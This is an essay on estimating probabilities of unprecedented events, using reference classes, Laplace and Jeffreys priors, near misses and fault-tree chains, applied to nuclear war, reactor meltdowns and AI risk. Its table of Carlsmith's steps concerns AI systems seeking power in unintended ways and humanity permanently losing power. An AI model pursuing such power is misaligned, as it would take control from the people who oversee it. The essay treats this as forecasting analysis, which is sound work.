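| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of extinction per invention | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

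Few of these are base rates in the ordinary sense. No alleged extinction threat has ended humanity, so the first row consists of estimates from models. One assumes that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but not negligible, and extends the curve to 8 billion deaths. The last row comes from a formula that turns a record of zero extinctions into a small positive probability, and Freitas-Groff warns that the result depends heavily on the formula's starting assumption. The rate also falls if he counts inventions separately instead of by category, because the same lack of extinctions then covers more cases.

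The species class uses real counts, but the resulting rate depends heavily on which animals count as examples of a new intelligence. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, went extinct after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only example. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also much cleverer than most animals, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have never driven another species extinct. He therefore also divides the 50% by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%.

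Each version has some merit. People who worry about AI usually compare it with humans, not with gorillas, because they expect it to have whatever let humans dominate. But chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence isn't enough by itself. A closer match to the human position might be the other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread. By a rough count, our genus has about 18 species, of which perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of us, and even that is disputed.

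Freitas-Groff then has to convert the pace of biology into the pace of AI. If AI changes the world as slowly as a new species does, little happens in fifty years. If its progress depends on how much computation it performs, fifty years is enough for it to do everything humans have done to other species. He gives the two assumptions equal weight for takeover, which halves his average for the species class from an eventual 12% of resources to 6% within fifty years. The other takeover classes have higher arithmetic means: 20% from the share of resources that governments and companies control, 14% from the chance that a major invention transforms society, and 30.5% from projections of how much of the economy AI will automate.

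He combines the classes by giving most weight to the species class, then to the other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. The overall prior for extinction is about 4% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean, which he calculates from odds. For example, if two equally weighted classes give 10% and 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.33%. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest figure, while the lowest also strongly affects the geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

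The results are rough, as Freitas-Groff says repeatedly, and at least two of the averages can't be right. The geometric mean for existing AI systems, 0.14%, is above the highest estimate it summarises. The arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest estimate in that class, 34.3%. The weights in those classes may add up to less than one, which would push an arithmetic mean down and a geometric mean up. These classes have little weight in the extinction total, so the mistake probably matters more for takeover.

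He is open about how much judgement the exercise requires. He chooses which cases belong to each class, how to define the outcome and how much weight to give each estimate. He also makes subjective judgements about whether an invention would have seemed threatening in advance, when a product defect counts as a catastrophe, and whether to use a yearly risk or a risk per event. He recommends the results only as a starting point for further adjustment.

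His full range for extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is far too wide to serve as a base rate as Fox's 40% did. I put more trust in his conditional conclusion that the more someone relies on the comparison with humans and other animals, the more worried they should be. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on when human-level AI might arrive uses four reference classes and has the same difficulty with weak comparisons.

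### Failed predictions of doom

Sceptics about AI catastrophe often use a different reference class, past predictions of the end of the world. Those predictions were all wrong, so the sceptics conclude that the latest one is probably wrong too.

Hanson proposed a general version of this in October 2005, in a mailing-list exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and called it unprecedented. The share of those events that happened would give a useful estimate for the next one, even for a forecaster who knew nothing else about it. He did not carry out the count. Yudkowsky objected that if no reference class is immediately obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

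Hanson's class consists of predictions, while the classes in the table consist of events or things. If 200 new technologies appear and two cause a disaster, the base rate per technology is 1%. If people issue 1,000 warnings about those technologies and 50 turn out to be right, the success rate per warning is 5%. The rate per warning depends partly on how dangerous technologies are and partly on how readily people issue warnings. It would fall if newspapers started printing many more baseless warnings, even though technology was no safer.

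Bayes' rule helps show what a poor record of predicting disaster implies. Suppose the prior for disaster is 1%, and that people predict disaster for every technology that will cause one and for half of those that won't. A prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to about 2%. If people predict disaster for every technology, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%. A long list of false alarms can therefore make a new alarm uninformative. The new alarm would lower the probability below 1% only if people were less likely to predict disaster when one is coming than when one isn't.

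If 5% of disaster predictions come true, that rate is already conditional on somebody having predicted disaster, so a forecaster who uses it as the prior shouldn't update again because people are predicting disaster.

Predictions of human extinction pose two more problems. "Failed predictions" is a class selected by outcome, so its failure rate is 100% by definition, and the forecaster needs to count all predictions of extinction instead. But anyone alive to count them will find no successes, whether the danger was small or large. Predictions of lesser disasters, such as famines, wars and financial crashes, would make a fairer test because people would survive to record either outcome. They are also less similar to extinction, so the forecaster must again trade similarity for usable cases.

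The record of failed prophecies is still a good reason not to be persuaded merely because many people are alarmed. It matters less when judging an argument about how a disaster would happen, because readers can assess that argument without relying on the reputation of whoever makes it.

### Reference class tennis

Someone who expects disaster from AI can cite the megafauna as a reference class. A sceptic can answer with the failed prophets, and the first person can reply with another class. People who argue about forecasts call this "reference class tennis". The objection, as Freitas-Groff describes it, is that the two sides may trade classes until their argument is no different from one about intuitions.

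Both sides have reason to suspect the other. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* complains that in cases like these people search selectively for a class that supports what they already think. Another expects to hear excuses for why the next case is an exception, and recalls people saying that the old rules didn't apply to the dotcom economy. It is easy to choose a class after deciding on the answer, or to explain away an inconvenient one, without noticing.

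In the 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky proposed restricting the method to past cases that come close to being independent draws from the same distribution, and he said that there was no outside view for the arrival of AI. Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had never required this and that people can learn from much looser comparisons. Yudkowsky's standard seems too strict, since even railways differ in terrain, length and management. A milder test requires that the new case differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. A subway in a new city usually passes this test, but superhuman AI fails it for most of the classes above. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and hold that extinction from AI has no reference class at all.

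Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others even when there are many. That is true, but he also needs a way to stop people from finding their own side's classes more plausible.

One remedy is to list the classes before looking up their rates. This should work well for a city planning a subway, because the planners probably don't know which group of past projects had the worst overruns. It works less well when everybody already knows the outcomes, such as whether mammoths survived the arrival of humans or whether any doomsday prophet was right. Having an opponent nominate half the list might help more, but the list still has to be quite specific. A forecaster who writes down "newly arrived intelligent species" in advance can still choose later whether to divide by one, eight or 450.

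Another remedy is to report the rates from all the candidate classes instead of one favourite. This prevents a forecaster from hiding inconvenient classes and shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. But the range of rates isn't a confidence interval. Its ends depend on which extreme classes the forecaster thought to include, and adding one strange class can widen it tenfold. A reader who sees "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6" still doesn't know whether the true probability is likely to fall inside that range.

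A forecaster can also weight classes by their similarity to the case and say which similarities matter. The table shows how the estimate changes if we keep only Freitas-Groff's averages for species and for other extinction threats and vary the weights between them.

| Weight on species | Weight on extinction threats | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 0.25% |
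| 50% | 50% | 3.3% | 0.014% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.7% | 0.0008% |

Changing the weights moves the arithmetic mean by a factor of nine and the geometric mean by a factor of more than 300. People who state their weights can therefore still reach very different numbers, but they can see what they disagree about. A person who gives the species class 90% might say that the most important feature is a rival with its own goals, which an asteroid doesn't have. Someone else might reply that people get to design AI, whereas mammoths didn't design humans. Both are arguing about what would cause or prevent extinction, which is the kind of reasoning Kahneman and Tversky assigned to the inside view. I don't see how anyone could choose the weights without it.

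### Many predictions and single ones

Modern statistical models make predictions about thousands of people at a time, and each prediction has its own reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert argue that the arbitrariness of choosing a reference class shrinks at this scale rather than adding up.

Suppose two models predict whether patients will return to hospital within 12 weeks. Both match the overall rate and the rates in all the usual groups, but they disagree about 1,000 patients, giving them average chances of 30% and 10%. Those patients form a reference class, so the hospital can test the models by counting how many return within 12 weeks. If 280 do, the model that gave 10% was clearly wrong about this group, and its makers can correct it. The models can't keep disagreeing substantially about a large share of patients while both fit the data, because the hospital can test them on the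 patients they disagree about.

The method needs a large group of cases on which the models disagree. If two forecasters give 30% and 10% for a single event, neither outcome would refute either forecast. Roth and Tolbert accept that this problem remains for individual predictions. Their result helps with an unprecedented event mainly if the forecaster has also made many other forecasts by the same method. Others can then check the method's accuracy on those forecasts, though they have to assume that it carries over to the unprecedented case.

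*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) makes the more radical claim that every probability is the output of a prediction method. The forecaster simplifies the situation into a description, then applies a rule that turns the description into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have used a different description. Even the odds in roulette depend on ignoring most of the facts about the wheel and the ball. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used some of those facts and predicted the results better.

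On this view, choosing a reference class is one way of choosing a description, and no true probability of the single case lies behind the different answers. The reference class problem then stops being a puzzle about which number is real, much as it does in Hájek's proposal. What matters is whether the predictions are useful, and Höltgen ties this to calibration. A set of predictions $p_1, \dots, p_d$ is calibrated if

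$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ten predictions of 30% are calibrated if three of the events happen. Someone with calibrated predictions knows how many events to expect, though not which ones, and can plan accordingly if each event matters equally.

The condition that every event matter equally is a serious limitation here. A single event either happens or doesn't, so a forecast for it alone can match the outcome only if the forecast is exactly 0 or 1. A prior of 4% therefore can't be calibrated by itself, though it could be calibrated as one of a hundred forecasts about new technologies. But the person relying on those forecasts would have to care equally about each outcome, and few people care as much about a failed product launch as about human extinction.

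## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, so by 2026 there had been at least two nuclear states for 77 years. The observed rate of nuclear exchange is 0 in 77 years. Few people would conclude that an exchange next year is impossible, but a forecaster needs more than this record to get a number above zero. The forecaster can add a prior for the yearly chance, or use evidence from events that have happened, such as smaller disasters, near misses or failures of single components.

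### Different answers from the same 77 years

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the best-known answer in the eighteenth century. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance $p$ of an exchange, and the forecaster starts out thinking that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the yearly chance is $p$, the probability of $n$ years in a row without an exchange is $(1-p)^n$. Multiplying the prior by this probability and rescaling so that the total comes to 1 gives the posterior distribution:

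$$f(p \mid n) = \frac{(1-p)^n}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq} = (n+1)(1-p)^n$$

The chance for next year is the average value of $p$ under this distribution:

$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

With $n = 77$ this is 1/79, or about 1.3%. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains the formula as a simple count with two "virtual" observations added, one year with an exchange and one without. The count is then one exchange in 79 years.

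The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, with density proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It puts more weight near 0 and 1, which suits the idea that many things are almost certain either to happen or not to. Using it is like adding half a year with the event and half a year without it to the record, so after $n$ years without the event, the chance for next year is $0.5/(n+1)$. After 77 such years, that is 0.5/78, or about 0.6%.

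A third formula, the "rule of three", gives an upper bound. It answers the question of how high the yearly chance could be before a clean record became a real surprise. If a surprise means something with a probability below 5%, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 77 years without a nuclear exchange, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of one is about 3.9%. If the yearly chance were any higher, the world would have had less than about a one in twenty chance of going that long without an exchange.

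The rule of three can be calculated without a prior, but it only excludes high values and doesn't indicate where below 3.9% the chance lies. Saying "there is a 95% probability that the chance is below 3.9%" requires a prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that of the common ignorance priors, only the uniform prior and one named after Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. The Jeffreys prior gives about 2.5% instead of 3.9%. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable way to handle a count of zero in classical statistics, which doesn't use priors.

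Now suppose the forecaster had thought in 1949 that the chance of an exchange in the first year was 1 in 1,000. This is the first-trial probability, the chance assigned to an event before any trials have been observed. The forecaster could treat it as 1,000 virtual observations, one year with an exchange and 999 without. Adding the 77 real years without an exchange lowers the estimate to 1 in 1,077, or about 0.09%.

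| Prior | Chance for the first year | Chance for next year, after 77 quiet ones | 95% sure the yearly chance is below | Chance of an exchange in the next 77 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 50% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 29% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.28% | 7% |

The record is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the prior. Over the 77 years, Laplace's forecaster came down from 50% to 1.3%. The forecaster who started at 1 in 1,000 learned almost nothing, because with a risk that small, 77 years would pass without the event about 93% of the time anyway. A record of this length is good evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, but it hardly helps distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

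Laplace's rule assigns a 50% probability to the first trial. Davidson thinks this is the main problem with using the rule to forecast human-level AI, and the nuclear case has the same problem. Many people in 1949 feared a nuclear war, but even they would probably not have put the chance of one in the coming year at 50%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) criticizes the usual ignorance priors because they are symmetrical and so put half their weight on chances above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a rare harm. In one of the paper's examples, a dye that radiologists inject for scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye reacts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A doctor who took that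 bound as the new dye's risk would reject the dye even though no patient had reacted to it.

One proposal is to start from the old dye's risk instead. This prior has an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimate falls to 0.022%. This makes better use of what doctors know, though someone still has to judge that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one. A nuclear exchange has no comparable case from which to start.

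A high estimate isn't always the cautious one, either. Smith's newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. To find the chance that she had it, her father needed the false-positive rate, but there had never been a false positive. Using the rule of three for that rate gives Casey a little under a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using a rate of zero makes it certain. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose a prior of 1 in 1,000 for the false-positive rate, as in the last row of the table, which gives about 5%. The supposedly safe upper bound therefore made the disease look less likely than it was. Overestimating a risk is the more familiar problem. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never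 appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make these side effects look more common than they are.

All these formulas also assume that the chance is the same every year. It was surely higher in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in most years since. Treating the 77 years as repeated trials of the same thing is a judgement the forecaster makes before doing any arithmetic.

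### Why knowing nothing doesn't settle the prior

Even a forecaster who knew nothing could have more than one reasonable prior. The usual argument for a single prior is the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities if the forecaster has no reason to favour one over another. But those probabilities depend on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, as they do in the classical account of probability.

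The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we know nothing else, the chance that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less depends on whether we assume that all lengths, all areas or all volumes are equally likely. If every length is equally likely, the chance is 1/2. A cube with a side of 1 cm has faces of 1 square centimetre, and the largest possible face is 4 square centimetres, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. Its volume is 1 cubic centimetre out of a possible 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

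How much this matters depends on how much the forecaster already knows. The encyclopedia entry *Principle of indifference* uses cubes whose sides are between 3 and 5 cm. The midpoints of the ranges for length, area and volume correspond to sides of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 cm, which differ too little to cause a dispute. The disagreement becomes serious when the range is wide, and the range of plausible values for the chance of an unprecedented event may be very wide.

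For example, the forecaster could treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a yearly chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 is as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the range runs from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a million, the chance of a nuclear exchange next year is about 0.14%, roughly a ninth of Laplace's figure. If the range runs down to 1 in a billion, the chance is 0.08%. The forecaster has to choose the lower end, and the 77 years provide little evidence for that choice.

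Dividing the outcomes differently can change the answer even more. Laplace also had a rule for more than two outcomes. With $t$ possible outcomes and $N$ observations, an outcome that has occurred $n_j$ times has a chance of

$$\frac{n_j + 1}{N + t}$$

of being next. If the outcomes are "no exchange", "limited exchange" and "all-out exchange", the two kinds of exchange get 1/80 each, or 2.5% together. That is double the earlier figure, and nothing has changed except the list. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs. A forecaster who listed each pair as a separate outcome would put the chance of an exchange next year at 36/114, or about 32%.

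The choice of time unit does less harm here. Laplace's rule would have given a 92% chance of an exchange within the first year if applied to months, compared with 50% if applied to years. After 77 years, though, both give 1.3% for the next year, because the real observations far outnumber the virtual ones.

The Jeffreys prior was an attempt to solve the cube problem. Its formula gives equivalent results whether the forecaster works with the chance, its square or its logarithm. But the formula depends on how the forecaster plans to collect the data. A forecaster who plans to watch for a fixed number of years gets the prior above. One who plans to watch until the first nuclear exchange gets a different prior, which gives no usable answer if no exchange has happened yet. Jeffreys came to regard such priors as conventions, which seems right. A convention can help people compare results, but it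 isn't evidence about nuclear war.

### Kinds of event nobody has imagined

So far the forecaster has had a list of outcomes, even if there was a dispute about how to write it. Someone forecasting in 1850 couldn't have listed a nuclear exchange, because nobody had the idea of a nuclear weapon, so they had no belief about it that could be wrong. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes this from the case in which someone considers an event, gives it a probability of zero and then sees it happen.

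His example is a naturalist in unfamiliar country who expects to see crows and comes across a giant panda. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested a rule for such cases, which adds one spare category to Laplace's list for "something new". If the naturalist knows of $t$ species in advance and has made $N$ sightings, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is

$$\frac{1}{N + t + 1}$$

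Zabell shows that an urn produces exactly these probabilities. It starts with one ball of a different colour for each of the $t$ known species, plus a black ball. Each ball drawn is put back with another ball, which is the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. After $N$ draws the urn holds $N + t + 1$ balls, only one of them black, so a new species becomes less likely as $N$ grows.

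De Morgan didn't explain why anyone should believe the urn. Zabell's justification is that the naturalist can't have opinions about pandas in advance, but can have opinions about patterns of repetition. The naturalist's notes might read "first kind, second kind, first kind again". Suppose any two sets of notes are equally probable if they contain the same number of kinds seen once, the same number seen twice and so on. Using a theorem that the mathematician John Kingman proved in 1978, and a natural choice of ignorance prior for this setting, Zabell finds that when no species are known in advance the chance of a new kind is

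$$\frac{\theta}{N + \theta}$$

where $\theta$ is a positive number that measures how varied the world is. De Morgan's rule is the case $\theta = 1$.

This is an achievement, since it wasn't obvious that anyone could reason consistently about things they had never thought of. But the forecaster has to choose $\theta$. After 77 observations, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is 1.3% if $\theta$ is 1 and 11.5% if it is 10. For a fixed $\theta$, the number of kinds already seen doesn't matter, so a naturalist who saw 77 different species would get the same answer as one who saw 77 crows. A sensible naturalist would treat the number of species as evidence about $\theta$, which requires a prior for $\theta$.

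The formula also gives the chance of *some* new kind of event, without indicating what it would be or whether it would do harm. It supports reserving some probability for events that aren't on the list, but it can't give the probability of a particular disaster that somebody has already described.

### From small asteroids to large ones

No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists have a fairly good idea of how often one should. Narayanan and Kapoor outline the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises and extend that relationship to sizes they have never observed. They estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe by combining data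 from nuclear weapons tests with physical assumptions about how much dust would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

A common form for such a relationship is a power law:

$$N(E) = N_0 \left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{-b}$$

where $N(E)$ is the number of impacts a year with energy of at least $E$, and $N_0$ is the number with energy of at least $E_0$. With made-up figures, suppose there is one impact a year at energy $E_0$ or above, and the small impacts suggest that $b$ is 0.9. An impact a million times as energetic should then occur about once in 250,000 years. If $b$ is really 0.8, the answer is once in 63,000 years, and if it is 1.0, once in a million. A small error in the slope becomes a factor of four when the forecaster extends the line this far.

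The main judgement is that the line continues. For asteroids this is reasonable, because the same physical process produces small and large ones, and astronomers can check the result by counting large asteroids through telescopes and old craters on the ground. It is harder to justify plotting how often wars reach various death tolls and extending the line to a nuclear war, because nuclear weapons change the process. They may make governments more careful, in which case the line gives too high a frequency, or they may let a small war become an enormous one within hours, in which case the frequency may be too low. Freitas-Groff's extrapolated figure for biological attacks needs the same kind of assumption.

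Narayanan and Kapoor accept the asteroid estimate because it concerns a purely physical system, and they doubt that anything similar can work for AI. A reader's comment on their essay adds another difference. Forecasters can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth without considering what people do, and then estimate how much a deflection scheme would help. But AI exists only because people build it, so an estimate of its risk has to include an assumption about how hard they will try to make it safe.

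### Near misses

A nuclear exchange has never happened, but several things have looked like the beginning of one. In 1983, for instance, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The forecaster can use such incidents by splitting the yearly chance in two:

$$\text{yearly chance} = \text{near misses per year} \times \text{chance that a near miss becomes the event}$$

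If there were 10 near misses in 77 years, and each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, the yearly chance was about 0.65%.

The count of 10 is a judgement, because governments keep many incidents secret and the forecaster has to decide which of the known ones to include. Counting every faulty warning gives a much longer list than counting only crises in which leaders discussed using the weapons. This choice needn't distort the estimate much, provided the forecaster gives minor incidents a lower chance of escalating.

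The figure of 1 in 20 is harder to defend. None of the 10 near misses led to an exchange, so the forecaster again has a count of zero, this time from 10 trials instead of 77. Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance that the next near miss leads to an exchange, and a yearly chance of about 1.1%. The Jeffreys version gives 0.5/11 and about 0.6%. The yearly chances are almost the same as before, so the near misses have added very little information.

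Near misses are more informative when we know what stopped each one. If three separate safeguards still stood between a false alarm and a nuclear launch, the incident was less dangerous than one in which everything depended on a single officer. An investigator can sometimes estimate how often such safeguards fail. People still disagree about how to interpret the same incident, because a false alarm that an officer catches shows both that alarms can be false and that officers can catch them. A forecaster who considers only one of these facts will raise or lower the estimate too far.

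### Multiplying along a chain of steps

A more ambitious method than estimating how often safeguards fail is to describe every step on the way to the disaster and multiply the steps' probabilities. The classic example is the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. No commercial water-cooled reactor in the US had ever melted down, so there were no past meltdowns to count.

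His team started from things that could go wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and drew a branching diagram of what might follow, depending on whether the electric power stayed on, the emergency cooling worked and the containment building held. To find the chance that a system such as the emergency cooling would fail, they worked backwards to the pumps, valves and operators it relied on. Engineers had records for many of these parts. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that route leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years. By adding up all the routes, the team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

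In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel couldn't say whether the estimates were too high or too low. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. Over that time, the study's rate implies about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown, and a rate ten times higher implies 22%. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher rate. This likelihood ratio is considerable for one event but doesn't prove the study wrong.

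The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a chain of this kind in 2021 to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. He considered AI systems that can make plans, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had occurred. The table adds two variations, in which the first five probabilities move by ten percentage points.

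| Step | Ten points lower | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
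| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **1.8%** | **5.1%** | **12%** |

Few people could say confidently whether the chance of the third step was 30%, 40% or 50%, yet leaning slightly one way at every step changes the result by a factor of almost seven. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and shifting most of the steps by about ten points is enough to cause a revision that large.

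Carlsmith's estimate uses the same arithmetic as Rasmussen's, but valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, while all six of Carlsmith's numbers are his own judgements, with no comparable counts behind them. Splitting the question up may still help, because a critic can say which step seems wrong instead of just calling 5% too high, though the splitting itself can influence what people judge likely.

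### Missing paths, linked steps and wrong models

A chain covers only the routes somebody thought of. If Carlsmith's six steps have a 5% chance of all happening, that is the chance of one kind of catastrophe, and quoting it as the total risk from AI assumes that the other kinds add nothing. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, sort possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. They think nobody can anticipate every route to an AI disaster. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

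Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each one is, with the two groups repeating this indefinitely. They take the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate the cost of a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has ever happened. They expect the process to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because writing a scenario out in detail can show that it depends on very unlikely events.

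This should produce a longer list of routes, but the Atlanta exercise is weaker support for the probabilities. Insurers mainly had to estimate the losses, which they can work out from property values and wind direction. Someone would have to estimate the chance of the bombing another way. The process also can't show how much danger remains in the routes still missing from the list.

Multiplication also gives the wrong answer when one failure makes another more likely. Suppose each of two cooling systems fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But if 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, that cause alone produces a double failure once in 100,000 times. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to some insulation. The fire burned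 through cables that served several safety systems, so those systems failed together.

Each probability should assume that the earlier steps have occurred, as Carlsmith's do, but this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 90% chance for each of six steps, or safe, with a 30% chance for each. The average for any one step is 60%, and multiplying six of those together gives 4.7%. But the correct chance that all six steps occur is about 27%, the average of 53% in the dangerous world and 0.07% in the safe one. Each step that occurs makes the dangerous world more probable, so to get 27% by multiplying, the forecaster must raise the chances from 60% for the first step to 75% for the second, 84% for the third and so on. Forecasters can easily forget to do this when they judge the six steps separately.

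Finally, the whole model may be wrong. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor recall, Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. The suspect is searching for a jewel in one of six busts, and Holmes can be exact only because he has assumed everything else about the man's behaviour. Outside fiction, the forecaster has to allow for the chance that such assumptions fail:

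$$P = P(\text{model right}) \times P_{\text{model}} + P(\text{model wrong}) \times P_{\text{otherwise}}$$

Suppose a reactor model estimates the risk at 1 in 20,000, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real risk is 1 in 100. The combined risk is then about 1 in 6,700. Two-thirds of it comes from the 1% and the 1 in 100, neither of which came from the model. AI as Normal Technology concludes that anyone who makes this correction is guessing, since no model can estimate the chance that it is mistaken.

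Engineers can look at how earlier safety studies turned out to get some idea of how often such models are wrong and by how much. The reactor industry, for example, can now compare its predictions with decades of operation. Carlsmith's chain has no such record, so the forecaster has to judge both the chance that it is wrong and what the risk would be if it were.

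## A prior built from weak reference classes: the 2021 estimate for human-level AI

Carlsmith's chain started with a 65% chance that powerful AI systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070. In March 2021 his colleague Davidson gave a similar milestone about a 20% chance by 2100. The two figures needn't conflict, because Davidson's is only a prior, which he set without looking at how well AI research was going.

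Open Philanthropy, the foundation where both men worked, published the report. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, the year a conference at Dartmouth launched AI research, and had received only yearly updates since. The updates cover the number of AI researchers, the amount of computing they use and whether anyone has built human-level AI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He put the probability of human-level AI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

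He notes that the 8% is technically a posterior, because it already accounts for 64 years without success. It is a prior relative to the evidence the isolated forecaster never sees, such as what AI systems could do in 2020 and what experts expected of them.

### The trouble with Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule, the obvious way to turn 64 years of failure into a probability, gives a 1/66 chance of human-level AI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Neither figure looks absurd, but the rule starts with a 50% chance in the first year, so a forecaster who used it in 1956 would have given human-level AI a 91% chance within the first ten years of research.

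Davidson rejected the rule for this reason. People knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Under Laplace's rule, only the record of failure lowers the forecaster's estimate, so someone who starts out far too confident is still somewhat overconfident 64 years later.

The early forecasts also depend on how long a trial lasts, as they did for a nuclear exchange. The 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

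A common rule of thumb has the same fault. People sometimes reason that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Someone who applied this to a building finished a month ago would expect it to stand for only another month.

One reader pointed out that a forecaster who rules out human-level AI before 2028 and then applies Laplace's rule gets about 10% for 2036, which is inside Davidson's range. The rule gives a sensible answer in 2028 only because the record is so long by then, and it would have been no help in 1960.

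### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability can take any value, whereas Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes is how many of the virtual observations are successes, and Laplace's rule uses one. The fewer there are, the faster failure lowers the estimate.
- The start date determines which years count as failures. He mostly used 1956.
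- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in research or computing.

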